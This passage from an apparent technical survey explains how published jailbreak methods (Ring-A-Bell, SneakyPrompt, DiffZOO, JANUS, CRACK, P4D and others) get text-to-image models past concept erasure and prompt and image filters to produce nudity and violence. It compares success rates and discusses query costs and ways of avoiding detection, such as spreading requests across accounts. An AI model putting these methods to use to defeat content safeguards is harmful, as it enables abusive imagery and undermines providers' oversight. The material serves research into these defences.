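The two differences are (0.8, 0.1) and (0.6, −0.1), and their average is (0.7, 0). Averaging cancels the effect of the setting and leaves only stripes. If the starting prompt is "a horse by a river", at (0.1, 0.6), a strength of 2 puts the target at (1.5, 0.6). Suppose the search can choose from three token strings, with embeddings (0.2, 0.6), (0.9, 0.1) and (1.3, 0.5). Their squared distances from the target are 1.69, 0.61 and 0.05, so the search picks the third.

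Suppose the erasure subtracts 0.6 from the stripes number, and the model draws stripes only when the result is above 0.5. Both zebra prompts fail, with 0.3 and 0.2, but the string that the search found still has 0.7, so the stripes come back. With a strength of 1, the target would have had only 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Real erasure is far less tidy, and a real embedding in early Stable Diffusion has 77 × 768 numbers, but this simplified example shows why overshooting the concept can help.

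Hsu and colleagues tried Ring-A-Bell on two harmless concepts, cars and Van Gogh's style. Its prompts made a version of Stable Diffusion draw cars again after ESD had removed them, and brought back Van Gogh's style in models edited with three different erasure methods. Hsu and colleagues show sample images for these cases but give no success rates.

### Results from 2023

For the main experiment, Hsu and colleagues took 95 nudity prompts and 250 violence prompts from Schramowski and colleagues' collection of real users' prompts. They built the concept vectors from 50 pairs for nudity and 30 for violence. They generated one image per prompt and evaluated the images with NudeNet, a nudity detector, and Q16, a classifier of inappropriate images. Besides ESD and three strengths of Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), they tested negative prompts, which steer sampling away from listed words, and two fine-tuning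 methods, Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not. The table gives the ASR-1 in percent. "Filter on" means that Stable Diffusion's image filter checked the results.

| Model | Nudity: original prompts | Nudity: Ring-A-Bell | Nudity: Ring-A-Bell, filter on | Violence: original prompts | Violence: Ring-A-Bell | Violence: Ring-A-Bell, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 52.6 | 93.7 | 30.5 | 60.4 | 96.4 | 82.8 |
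| ESD | 12.6 | 35.8 | 9.5 | 42.4 | 54.0 | 49.2 |
| SLD, maximum | 2.1 | 42.1 | 7.4 | 16.0 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| SLD, strong | 12.6 | 61.1 | 12.6 | 20.8 | 50.0 | 44.0 |
| SLD, medium | 30.5 | 91.6 | 35.8 | 34.0 | 76.4 | 68.4 |
| Negative prompts | 4.2 | 34.7 | 8.4 | 28.0 | 80.0 | 68.0 |
| Concept Ablation | 59.0 | 89.5 | 37.9 | 62.0 | 97.6 | 85.2 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 37.9 | 68.4 | 28.4 | 50.4 | 79.6 | 74.4 |

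The first row is a control, since the model has no erasure to defeat. Ring-A-Bell still raised the rate for nudity from 52.6% to 93.7%, because many of the original prompts only hint at the concept and the method adds more of it. Some of the gain against the protected models must have the same cause. But this can't explain the whole gain, since the rate for nudity against the maximum setting of SLD rose twentyfold. For violence, the attack almost completely failed against the same setting.

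Hsu and colleagues also report a "union" result, which counts a prompt as successful if any of three versions of the attack works. On that measure, the success rate for nudity rises to 55.8% against ESD and 100% against medium SLD. These figures are based on three attempts per prompt, so they are not comparable with those in the table.

The remaining tests suggest that distance between embeddings is an imperfect guide to success. Longer strings give the search more tokens to adjust, but against ESD the success rate for nudity was 35.8% with 16 tokens and 20.0% with 77. The algorithm may have found worse matches because longer strings are harder to search. For violence, the longest strings did best. Adding prompt pairs didn't always help either. With 20 pairs, all related to blood, the success rate for violence against ESD was 66.0%, but it fell to 54.0% when Hsu and colleagues added pairs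 about firearms and robbery, probably because Q16 detects blood more easily.

In September 2023 they also tried the method on four online services: Midjourney, DALL·E 2, Runway's Gen-2 and a hosted version of Stable Diffusion XL. The first three blocked nearly all the unedited prompts for nudity. The team then changed the prompts by hand, and reports that each needed an average of 36.75 token changes for Midjourney, 44.5 for DALL·E 2 and 33.5 for Gen-2, but only 1.33 for Stable Diffusion XL. Prompts for violence needed an average of 35.5 changes for DALL·E 2 and about five or fewer for the others.

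These counts show that the prompts from the search needed manual changes before use, but they are not success rates. The search did help in one DALL·E 2 example, where the manual changes alone failed in all five attempts but succeeded in all five when applied to a Ring-A-Bell prompt.

### Other searches that need only the encoder

QF-Attack came several months before Ring-A-Bell and has a different aim, which is to make an image lose what the prompt describes. It adds five characters to a prompt $x$ and chooses them to minimise

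$$\cos\big(\tau(x), \tau(x')\big)$$

When Zhuang and colleagues tested the attack on 20 everyday prompts, it lowered the average CLIP score from 0.277 to 0.203, while five random characters lowered it only to 0.271. A small change in spelling can therefore move the embedding a long way. The argument depends on smoothness in the embedding, not in the text.

A second version of QF-Attack removes one chosen object and leaves the rest of the scene mostly intact. It subtracts embeddings in pairs, as Ring-A-Bell does, but keeps only the dimensions in which the differences have the same sign. With ten pairs and the threshold Zhuang and colleagues chose, all ten differences must match. The search then tries to change the embedding in those dimensions. In one example, it removed a bicycle and kept the brick wall behind it.

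Hsu and colleagues adapted this version as a baseline for their own attack, but it had little success. On Stable Diffusion without erasure, its success rate for nudity was 51.6%, about the same as for the original prompts. This is weak evidence against QF-Attack, which can use only five characters and was designed to remove things from an image.

Wen and colleagues published PEZ, a general method for finding prompts, in 2023. It keeps a continuous vector for each token position, rounds each vector to the nearest real token, and uses the gradient at the rounded point to adjust the continuous vectors. Hsu and colleagues replaced the genetic algorithm with PEZ and kept the same target embedding. For nudity, the genetic algorithm did better against ESD (35.8% to 11.6%), but PEZ did better against negative prompts (56.8% to 34.7%). For violence, the genetic algorithm did better against every model.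 Since both searches had the same target, these differences come from which nearby token strings they found.

MMA-Diffusion's text attack also uses gradients, but works directly on tokens. It uses the gradients to shortlist replacement tokens that would bring the prompt's embedding closer to the target, tries some, and keeps the best. The target is the forbidden prompt's own embedding, without the shift that Ring-A-Bell adds, so this attack applies the embedding argument most directly. According to *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models* (2024), 1,000 steps of this search take around 12 minutes.

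### Where the argument breaks down

The argument assumes that the attacker's encoder gives the same embeddings as the target's. A provider can change the target's embeddings without changing the denoiser. Farashah and colleagues fine-tune the text encoder on 250 pairs of prompts until a second network can no longer distinguish the embeddings of forbidden prompts from those of harmless ones. The training takes about five seconds. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it reduced the success rate of Ring-A-Bell's prompts from 98.1% to zero and that of MMA-Diffusion's from 93.2% to 1.2%. With ESD, which edits the denoiser, the rates were 26.2% and 45.6%.

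An out-of-date copy of the encoder only partly explains this. Farashah and colleagues also ran white-box versions of the attacks against edited models. In a test with ten celebrities erased, the white-box version of Ring-A-Bell succeeded with only 0.8% of images. Few token strings seem to have still led to the embeddings that the attack needed.

Another of their experiments helps to explain why erasing a word is not enough. When they aligned only the tokens that name the concept, MMA-Diffusion's rate was 28.3%, compared with 1.2% when they aligned every token. In CLIP's text encoder, each token's vector can carry information from the tokens before it. In "a zebra in a field", the vector for "field" therefore contains some information about the zebra, which the denoiser can use. This may also be why MMA-Diffusion still succeeded with 75.5% of its prompts against UCE, which changes how the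 denoiser processes chosen embeddings.

*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) provides separate evidence that the encoder is the weak point. It replaced the text encoders in Stable Diffusion XL with versions trained to resist small changes in spelling and kept the rest of the pipeline the same. Under an attack like QF-Attack, the images stayed much closer to their captions than with the original encoders.

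Editing the denoiser works differently, because the attacker still knows the embedding but no longer knows what the model will draw from it. There is also a hard limit on what any prompt can achieve:

$$\max_{x'} h(\tau(x')) \;\le\; \max_{c} h(c)$$

A prompt can make the model draw zebras only if some embedding does. Ring-A-Bell's results show that ESD and the other methods had left some embeddings that still drew the removed concept and that ordinary tokens could produce. The same limit explains why removing material from the training data can help where a filter cannot. Hsu and colleagues thought such removal was one reason DALL·E 2 resisted more than the other services.

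The argument breaks if a language model rewrites the prompt before the text encoder processes it. If $R$ is the rewriting step, the denoiser receives $\tau(R(x'))$ instead of $\tau(x')$. Even if the attacker has matched the target embedding almost perfectly, the rewriter can drop the odd tokens that produced the match or turn them into a sensible sentence. The embedding still determines the image, but it now comes from a text that the attacker didn't write and may never see.

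The argument still holds when the generator has an image filter, but it no longer helps the attacker. Two prompts with the same embedding give the same images, so the filter blocks both equally often. To get past the filter more often, an attack has to produce different images. The table shows that the filter's effect depends on what it covers. The filter cut Ring-A-Bell's success rate on the unprotected model from 93.7% to 30.5% for nudity, but only from 96.4% to 82.8% for violence, as one would expect since the 17 concepts it covers are all sexual. A prompt filter that works on embeddings from the target's own text encoder will likewise treat a prompt that matches a forbidden one as forbidden.

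Zheng and colleagues criticise these methods more generally, because the attacker wants an adversarial prompt but the search optimises only similarity to a target. They tested MMA-Diffusion and QF-Attack on a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a prompt filter and an image filter, allowing eight images per prompt. They report success rates of 4.0% and 25.3% respectively, which may be too high. The paper defines the rate as the product of the shares that pass each stage, and its figures for those stages multiply to 1.2% and 10.6%. On DALL·E 3, a closed model, both attacks stayed below 2%.

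### Newer text encoders

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX no longer depend on CLIP alone but also use T5, a larger language model from Google. T5 handles complex sentences and spatial relations better than CLIP, according to *oboro* (2025). Some other systems use language models such as Gemma. According to *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025), the Stable Diffusion 3 series joins the token vectors from two CLIP encoders and T5 into one sequence, while FLUX.1 takes its token vectors only from T5 and uses CLIP for a single summary vector that adjusts the network's layers. An attacker who matches only the CLIP embedding therefore controls only part of what the denoiser receives.

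The argument doesn't require CLIP. T5 is public too, and an attacker could search with all the encoders. This would take more computation, since a T5 embedding in FLUX can have 256 × 4,096 numbers, nearly 18 times as many as CLIP's. It may also be less effective, judging by a test in *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025). They computed Ring-A-Bell's concept vector for nudity from 50 published pairs and looked up the closest single words in each encoder's vocabulary. They got five words for being undressed in CLIP, but unrelated words such as "matter", "taking" and "according" in T5.

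They conclude that Ring-A-Bell cannot be applied directly to FLUX, because T5 represents whole sentences whereas CLIP is sensitive to single words. Their success rates only partly support this. On FLUX.1 without erasure, ordinary prompts for nudity succeeded 44.0% of the time and Ring-A-Bell's prompts 40.4%. Against seven erased versions, Ring-A-Bell did better than ordinary prompts in three cases, worse in three and the same in one. But for violence, it raised the success rate on the model without erasure from 65.5% to 75.7% and did better against six of the seven erased versions. The word test may be too strict, since a vector that resembles no single word could still be close to the embedding of a longer string.

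Farashah and colleagues report higher success rates for the same FLUX model, 72.2% for Ring-A-Bell's prompts and 67.9% for MMA-Diffusion's. These rates depend heavily on how the images are scored. NudeNet flags areas of skin, and after erasure it counted clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs as successful attacks. When the team rescored the same pictures from the original FLUX with LlavaGuard, a model trained to assess the safety of whole images, the rates fell to 46.8% and 11.5%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the rates under NudeNet were 38.0% and 43.3%. But the Ring-A-Bell prompts printed in the paper for that model are readable English sentences that name the concept openly, so their success is little evidence of whether a match found in one encoder carries over to another.

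Prompts in ordinary language seem to transfer better between models. *PromptEvolver* (2026) searches for a readable description that makes a model reproduce a given picture, a harmless version of the attacker's problem. The descriptions it found with one FLUX model still outperformed a simpler method's on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Stable Diffusion XL, without further search. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports a similar result for adversarial prompts. Prompts developed against Stable Diffusion 1.4 still succeeded more than half the time on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX behind the same filters, a modest drop from their success rate on the original model.

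Different text encoders probably represent a clear description in similar ways, because developers train all of them to represent ordinary sentences. This training doesn't make them represent a jumble of tokens similarly, so a jumble may be close to a forbidden concept in only one version of CLIP.

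## What can an attacker learn by sending prompts and looking at the results?

An attacker whose surrogate encoder differs from the target's can't tell in advance whether a prompt will work, but can send it and find out. Each request tests the whole guarded system $\mathcal{T}$ at once, including the sampling process. With $s$ for the seed, the attacker sees only

$$Y = \mathcal{T}(x', s), \qquad Y = \text{an image or a refusal}$$

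The attacker chooses $x'$, and the service usually draws $s$ at random. The attacker doesn't need to know how $\mathcal{T}$ works, so they can try the same method with any denoiser, sampler or number of steps.

An image is more useful than a refusal because the attacker can score it with a classifier or CLIP. The attacks below differ mainly in how they use these results to choose the next prompt.

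### SneakyPrompt

SneakyPrompt (2023) was the first automated attack of this kind on safety filters. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker can send any prompt and learn whether the system blocked it, but can afford only a limited number of requests because services charge for them. The attacker also has unlimited use of a local text encoder as a surrogate for the system's own. DALL·E 2's encoder was not public, so the attacker had to use a related version of CLIP, which might not have been similar enough.

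The search starts from a blocked prompt, picks out the words most likely to have caused the refusal, and replaces each with three tokens. In the standard setting there are 29,127 tokens to choose from, which gives about 25 trillion replacements for a single word. A small neural network therefore learns which replacements are promising. It gives each one a probability, draws one, and receives a reward after the $q$-th request:

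$$r_q = \begin{cases} \cos\big(v_q, \hat\tau(x)\big), & \text{if an image comes back} \\[2pt] -\dfrac{q}{10\,Q}, & \text{if the system refuses} \end{cases}$$

Here $v_q$ is the CLIP vector of the returned image, $\hat\tau(x)$ is the local encoder's embedding of the original prompt, and $Q$ is the maximum number of requests, set to 60. The first line rewards images that keep the original meaning. The second penalises refusals, by an amount that grows from almost nothing to 0.1 as the requests run out. The reward compares the returned image with the prompt's embedding because the system never shows the image that the original prompt describes, which would be a more natural comparison.

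Training reduces the loss $-r_q \ln P(C_q)$, where $r_q$ is the reward and $P(C_q)$ is the probability that the network gave to the replacement it drew. A positive reward makes that replacement more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. This update needs only the value of the reward, so the attacker never has to calculate a gradient through the denoiser.

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six different filters and on DALL·E 2. They used 200 unsafe prompts written by ChatGPT and 100 prompts about cats and dogs for a filter that blocked those animals. In the table, "one-time" is the success rate of the search, and "re-used" is the success rate when they sent the successful prompts again.

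| Filter | What it checks | One-time (%) | Re-used (%) | Average requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Text | 100.00 | 100.00 | 2.3 |
| Text classifier | Text | 78.84 | 100.00 | 19.7 |
| Stable Diffusion's own filter | Image, against stored text vectors | 100.00 | 69.35 | 9.5 |
| Image classifier | Image | 100.00 | 71.52 | 17.2 |
| Classifier of CLIP image vectors | Image | 100.00 | 69.71 | 22.3 |
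| Cat and dog classifier | Image | 99.43 | 59.25 | 17.3 |
| DALL·E 2 | Not public | 57.15 | 100.00 | 24.5 |

The paper defines these rates as successes divided by queries, but a search that takes several queries per success could never reach 100% under that definition, so the one-time figures must be shares of the original prompts. A success also had to keep the original meaning, which makes the rates stricter than a plain bypass rate.

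Before SneakyPrompt, the known way to get past Stable Diffusion's own filter was to surround a forbidden description with unrelated detail by hand. Rando and colleagues did this after working out how the filter operates. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the manual method worked 33.30% of the time at the first attempt and 23.51% when prompts were reused, compared with 100% and 69.35% for SneakyPrompt. The comparison is rough because Yang and colleagues had only the few examples that Rando and colleagues had published. None of those examples got past DALL·E 2.

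Learning from the results mainly reduces the number of requests an attacker needs. Choosing replacements at random also succeeded with every prompt against Stable Diffusion's own filter, but it took an average of 1,094 requests, compared with 9.5 with learning.

The choice of local encoder made little difference to the re-use rate, which was 68.87% with an exact copy of the target's encoder and 69.35% with a different version of CLIP. The exact copy did give images closer to the originals. Another variant compares text embeddings locally and sends only the promising prompts to the target. It needed only 2.2 requests, but its re-use rate fell to 55.25%.

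SneakyPrompt has done much worse on newer systems. In the 2026 tests by Zheng and colleagues, it succeeded with 11.24% of prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5, even with eight images per prompt, and with 0.72% on DALL·E 3.

### Seeds and repeated attempts

The table shows a clear difference between filters that check text and filters that check images. A text filter gives the same result for the same text, so a prompt that passed once will keep passing until the operator changes the filter. An image filter checks a new picture each time because the seed has changed. Every re-used prompt worked on DALL·E 2, which suggests that its filter was blocking mainly on the text.

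The scores help explain why re-used prompts often fail against image filters. Yang and colleagues rescaled the scores so that anything above 0.5 was blocked. Stable Diffusion's own filter gave the original prompts' images an average of 0.546 and the successful attacks' images 0.441. The two other filters for unsafe images averaged 0.411 and 0.473 for the successful attacks' images. Many of these images probably only just passed, and a different seed could easily produce one that would be blocked.

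The search also favours prompts that got a lucky seed, because it stops as soon as an image succeeds. If a prompt works with 30% of seeds and the first seed is one of them, the one-time test records a success, but the prompt will fail 70% of the time when re-used with new seeds.

The chances at each stage multiply. Suppose a system forbids zebras, and an attacker's new prompt has a 50% chance of passing the prompt filter. If it passes, there is a 40% chance that the image shows a zebra, and if it does, a 60% chance that the image filter misses it. The chance of success with one image is

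$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.12$$

The last number has to be the filter's pass rate for pictures of zebras, because its pass rate for all pictures would be higher and make the attack look more successful than it is.

If the attacker tries four different prompts, each with an independent 12% chance, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - 0.12)^4 \approx 0.40$$

Four images from the same prompt are less useful, because the prompt filter gives the same answer all four times. The prompt has a 50% chance of passing, and each image then has a 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% chance of success:

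$$0.5 \times \big[1 - (1 - 0.24)^4\big] \approx 0.33$$

Even this is probably too high because, as the gap between ASR-1 and ASR-4 in Li and colleagues' tests showed, some prompts work much better than others. If $p$ is the chance that an image from a given prompt succeeds, and $p$ varies between prompts, then

$$\text{ASR-}4 = \mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-p)^4\big] \;\le\; 1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^4$$

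The inequality holds because each extra image adds less for a prompt that already works well. In *Token-Level Constraint Boundary Search for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a prompt filter and an image filter. They measured an ASR-1 of 22.0% and an ASR-4 of 52.5%. If every prompt had the same chance of success, the ASR-4 would have been 63.0%. An attacker who keeps failing is therefore often better off changing the prompt than trying another seed.

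### Estimating a gradient without access to the model

SneakyPrompt learns which replacements have worked. DiffZOO, the 2024 method of Dang and colleagues, tries to estimate how small changes to its choices would affect the result. It gives each word $i$ in the prompt a probability $z_i$ of being replaced, and gives each of 20 possible replacements a weight. It then draws a prompt from these probabilities, sends it to the target and runs a detector on the image. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the detector's output is from the one the attacker wants.

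With access to the model, an attacker could calculate the slope of $\mathcal{L}$ directly. Zeroth-order optimisation estimates it from outputs alone, by trying a slightly higher and a slightly lower value:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{\mathcal{L}(z_i + \delta) - \mathcal{L}(z_i - \delta)}{2\delta}$$

This works because $\mathcal{L}(z_i \pm \delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(z_i) \pm \delta\,\mathcal{L}'(z_i)$ for small $\delta$, so the subtraction leaves $2\delta$ times the slope.

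Suppose an attacker wants an image of a zebra, and the probability of replacing a certain word in the prompt is 0.5. The attacker tries 0.6 and gets an average loss of 0.40, then tries 0.4 and gets 0.52. The estimated slope is (0.40 − 0.52) / 0.2 = −0.6, so replacing the word more often seems to help. With a learning rate of 0.05, ordinary gradient descent would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.53.

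Such estimates require many measurements and are noisy. DiffZOO combines 12 pairs of measurements and repeats this 16 times, for a total of 384 measurements for one probability at one step. Its $\delta$ is only about 0.00001, a change so small that it will almost never affect which words the method draws, whereas a new seed can change the whole image. Unless both measurements in a pair use the same random draws, most of the difference between them will be due to chance, and dividing by $2\delta$ magnifies that difference.

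Dang and colleagues tested the method on versions of Stable Diffusion protected by six concept-erasure settings, using 100 prompts for nudity and 100 for violence. To see what the gradient estimates contribute, they also ran a version that chooses replacements at random but tries the same number of prompts.

| Attack | Nudity, average ASR (%) | Violence, average ASR (%) | Average time for nudity (hours) |
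|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 21.33 | 5.67 | – |
| SneakyPrompt | 17.00 | 6.83 | 0.6 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 42.67 | 23.17 | 24.2 |
| Random replacement | 49.83 | 80.13 | 2.2 |
| DiffZOO | 58.33 | 93.33 | 40.3 |

On nudity, DiffZOO leads random replacement by about 8.5 percentage points, though the paper gives this figure as its lead over earlier work. Its lead over Ring-A-Bell is nearly 16 points. Most of DiffZOO's advantage over the original prompts therefore comes from trying many replacements. The gradient estimates add a smaller gain at about 18 times the running time.

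The number of attempts can explain why random replacement does so well. DiffZOO tests up to 48 prompts for each original, eight at the start and eight after each of five steps, and stops at the first success. If each prompt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, about half of all searches would succeed.

Random replacement beat DiffZOO in three of four comparisons in a smaller test, which used 20 prompts per concept on older open versions of Stability AI's and OpenAI's generators. Dang and colleagues used these versions because network delays, query limits and refusals made a quantitative test of the live services impractical.

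### Searching over a distribution of prompts

JANUS, the 2026 method of Zheng and colleagues, has far less to learn from the target. It first builds two probability distributions over prompts without querying the system. One, $N_t$, produces prompts similar in meaning to the forbidden one. The other, $N_c$, produces prompts similar to a cleaned version with the forbidden words removed. The attack then draws from a mixture:

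$$p_\alpha(x') = \alpha\,N_t(x') + (1-\alpha)\,N_c(x')$$

Queries to the target adjust only $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1. The reward $R$ depends on whether an image gets through and how strongly a detector flags it, with an extra term that encourages variety. The direction in which to change $\alpha$ is the average of

$$R(x')\,\frac{N_t(x') - N_c(x')}{p_\alpha(x')}$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and a successful prompt has a probability of 0.03 under $N_t$ and 0.01 under $N_c$. The fraction is 0.02 / 0.02 = 1, so a positive reward raises $\alpha$ and later prompts will tend to be more explicit. If the prompt had been more likely under the cleaned distribution, the same reward would have lowered $\alpha$. As in SneakyPrompt, the calculation uses the reward but not its gradient.

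Zheng and colleagues used 200 prompts written by users of Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Both Stable Diffusion models had a prompt filter and an image filter.

| Target | Past the prompt filter (%) | ASR-1 (%) | ASR-4 (%) | ASR-8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 94.25 | 23.15 | 46.30 | 58.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 94.25 | 12.40 | 30.80 | 43.15 |
| DALL·E 3 | 12.98 | 0.00 | 1.33 | 3.39 |
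| Midjourney | 40.70 | – | 1.59 | 2.59 |

Midjourney has no ASR-1 because it makes at least four images per request. The paper's text reports an ASR-8 of 6.20% for Midjourney, but only for prompts that had passed the prompt filter. The DALL·E 3 result is also uncertain, since a separate test of the method's components gives 1.39% for the full attack.

In the same test, a version with only one distribution got 97.00% of its prompts past the filter on Stable Diffusion 3.5, slightly more than the full method. However, its ASR-8 was 26.87%, compared with 44.50% for the full method.

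### Several filters at once

A system with several filters blocks a request if any of them objects. If $h_k(x)$ is 1 when filter $k$ rejects prompt $x$ or its image, the attacker sees only

$$h(x) = \max_k h_k(x)$$

and doesn't learn which filter was responsible. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks*, show why this matters. Let $f_m$ and $f_n$ be the scores of two filters, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. If the attacker takes a small step of size $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers $f_m$ fastest, the other score changes by about

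$$-\varepsilon\,\langle \nabla f_m, \nabla f_n \rangle$$

When the two filters' gradients point in broadly opposite directions, moving a prompt away from one filter's limit brings it closer to the other's. For example, a longer description might avoid a forbidden word but produce a clearer picture of the forbidden thing.

The CRACK method uses three language-model agents. One rewrites the prompt, another runs local imitations of several kinds of filter to guess which kind is blocking the attack, and the third scores progress. The guess helps only if the local filters resemble the target's.

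Wen and colleagues also made 10,000 random paraphrases of unsafe prompts and counted those that passed the filters and kept their meaning. The share was 12.3% with one layer of filtering, 2.7% with two, and 0.4% with three. At those rates, someone trying paraphrases at random would need on average about 8, 37, and 250 attempts, respectively, to find one that works.

The next table gives success rates for prompts from Schramowski and colleagues' collection, measured with the Q16 detector. The first five rows are for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

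| Filter | CRACK, one-time (%) | CRACK, re-used (%) | SneakyPrompt, one-time (%) | SneakyPrompt, re-used (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 99.30 | 97.36 | 52.36 | 96.01 |
| Text classifier | 90.23 | 99.63 | 61.23 | 90.36 |
| Image classifier | 95.16 | 87.13 | 92.13 | 86.13 |
| Classifier of CLIP image vectors | 88.96 | 68.91 | 80.35 | 66.32 |
| Text and image together | 83.01 | 66.02 | 46.64 | 59.36 |
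| DALL·E 3 | 43.57 | 23.01 | 25.69 | 11.23 |

The hardest filter to pass depends partly on the attack. SneakyPrompt did much better against the image classifiers than against the text filters, while CRACK did well against both. The filter that checks text and image together was the hardest of the five for both attacks in the one-time test.

Re-used prompts again did best against text filters, but these rates are surprisingly high. According to the paper, Stable Diffusion's own image filter was active throughout, and new seeds should have triggered it fairly often. Yang and colleagues found a re-use rate of only 69.35% against that filter alone. On DALL·E 3, re-use succeeded about half as often as the original search. Unlike DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 may have been checking the images or rewriting the same prompt differently each time.

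The DALL·E 3 results also differ greatly between papers. Liu and colleagues report an ASR-4 of 73.3% for SneakyPrompt under Q16, compared with 25.69% here and 0.72% in Zheng and colleagues' test. The 30 prompts Liu and colleagues used were probably much easier, since ordinary prompts written by people, with no search, reached 60.0%.

### Fees, limits and traces

The number of queries is a standard measure of an attack's efficiency, but papers count queries differently. Wen and colleagues report 6 queries for CRACK and 39.96 for SneakyPrompt. They explain the 6 as two evaluations by CRACK's own agents in each of three rounds, so the figure seems to count the attacker's own evaluations instead of requests to the image service. If so, it is a poor guide to what a provider would charge or notice.

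Liu and colleagues' method uses an average of 532 queries per attack. At a hypothetical price of 4 cents per query, that would cost about $21 for each prompt attacked, compared with about $1 for the average of 24.5 queries that SneakyPrompt needed on DALL·E 2. SneakyPrompt's success rate was 57.15%, so if its average covers failed searches too, each working prompt would cost about $1.70.

These sums are small for a determined attacker, but they add up in large experiments. Liu and colleagues limited their DALL·E 3 test to 30 prompts because of the cost. Their search also uses the image filter's numerical score, which a commercial service would not normally reveal.

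Limiting requests can hinder an attacker more than charging a fee. In a test on local models with a cap of 100 queries, Liu and colleagues' method had an attack success rate (ASR-4) of 60.0%, and SneakyPrompt had 36.7%. DiffZOO would use all 100 queries before it finished estimating a single gradient.

Queries also leave a record. A search sends many versions of the same sentence, often from one account, and the provider refuses a large share of them. SneakyPrompt has a rule for what to do after five refusals in a row. As Peng and colleagues pointed out, a provider can easily spot a long run of queries like this. An attacker can spread the requests over several accounts or slow them down, but this takes more time and effort. Attacks that are prepared wholly offline or rely on known differences between filter and generator avoid leaving this record, but the attacker gets no feedback.

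Re-use helps attackers, because only one person has to search for a prompt that works. Yang and colleagues note that re-using a prompt saves queries and helps to avoid detection. Against a text filter, a shared prompt can work for everyone who receives it, and each user sends only one request, so the provider has no earlier refusals to link it to. The provider can block the prompt once it finds it, but may first have to notice the images.

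## How do attacks that use the model's weights find a prompt?

DiffZOO needs 384 measurements to estimate a single slope. An attacker with the weights can calculate the slope for every number in the prompt's token vectors at once, using backpropagation, the procedure developers use to train the model. A 16-token prompt in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 12,288 of these numbers. Working back from the finished image through every denoising step takes too much computation, so three attacks from 2023 avoid it. They take a picture that already shows the erased concept, add noise to it, and look for an input that makes the protected model remove the noise as an unprotected one would.

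### P4D

Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting4Debugging*, present P4D as a tool for developers, who have full access to their own models. Suppose a developer has erased zebras. The unprotected model, with weights $\theta^*$, first makes a picture from the prompt $x$, "a zebra in a field". The attack encodes the picture as a latent and adds noise to get $z_t$. Both models then predict the noise in this latent, the unprotected one from $x$ and the protected one, with weights $\theta$, from a candidate prompt $x'$. The search reduces the difference:

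$$\min_{x'}\ \lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \tau(x)) - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, \tau(x')) \rVert_2^2$$

If the two predictions agreed at every step, both models would produce the same zebra image from the same starting latent. The search makes them agree only roughly, and only on noisy versions of one picture.

P4D searches for tokens the way PEZ does, by adjusting continuous vectors and rounding them to real tokens. One version looks for 16 new tokens, and another keeps the original prompt and inserts a new token after every third one. Each search makes 3,000 updates, and each update takes one pass through each model. Every 50 updates, the program generates an image and keeps the prompt whose image is closest to the original picture. The gradient doesn't depend on these images.

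Chin and colleagues kept only prompts that produced the concept in the unprotected model and not in the protected one, so the success rate without an attack was zero by design. They generated three images per adversarial prompt and counted the attack as successful if any of the three showed the concept.

| Search | Cars, ESD (%) | French horns, ESD (%) | Nudity, ESD (%) | Nudity, SLD maximum (%) |
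|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 random tokens | 4.68 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 8.21 |
| Random tokens inserted into the prompt | 22.71 | 18.85 | 14.13 | 22.94 |
| P4D, 16 tokens | 40.42 | 62.62 | 50.65 | 25.67 |
| P4D, inserted tokens | 34.87 | 29.50 | 47.19 | 38.69 |
| Either version of P4D | 56.64 | 72.74 | 66.58 | 52.66 |

All 200 French horn cases used the same original prompt with different seeds, which limits how far the result generalizes. Random insertion also worked in about a fifth of the cases for both objects, so part of P4D's success doesn't depend on the gradient.

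Against SLD and negative prompts, P4D did better when the protection was off during the search and on for the test. With SLD's maximum setting, the success rate of P4D's 16-token version rose from 25.67% to 40.98%. Without its steering, SLD is the original Stable Diffusion, so this search used no information about the defence and only looked for another prompt with the same effect on the original model.

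Chin and colleagues compare this to "obfuscated gradients", a known problem in tests of image classifiers, where a defence makes the gradient less useful but leaves the weakness in place. A gradient attack can therefore fail even when adversarial prompts exist.

### From a classifier to an attack

UnlearnDiffAtk doesn't need the unprotected model. *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) derives the attack from the "diffusion classifier", which uses an image generator to recognise images. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) builds such a classifier from Stable Diffusion without further training. To identify a dog's breed, the classifier adds noise to the photo, has the denoiser predict that noise once with the prompt "Samoyed" and once with "Great Pyrenees", and chooses the breed with the smaller error.

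To see why this works, let $z$ be the latent of the photo and $c_1, \dots, c_n$ the embeddings of the possible labels. If all labels are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(c_i \mid z) = \frac{p(z \mid c_i)}{\sum_j p(z \mid c_j)}$$

Calculating $p(z \mid c)$ exactly is impractical, but diffusion models come with a lower bound on its logarithm. After dropping a small term and the weights for different steps, the bound is a constant minus the average prediction error:

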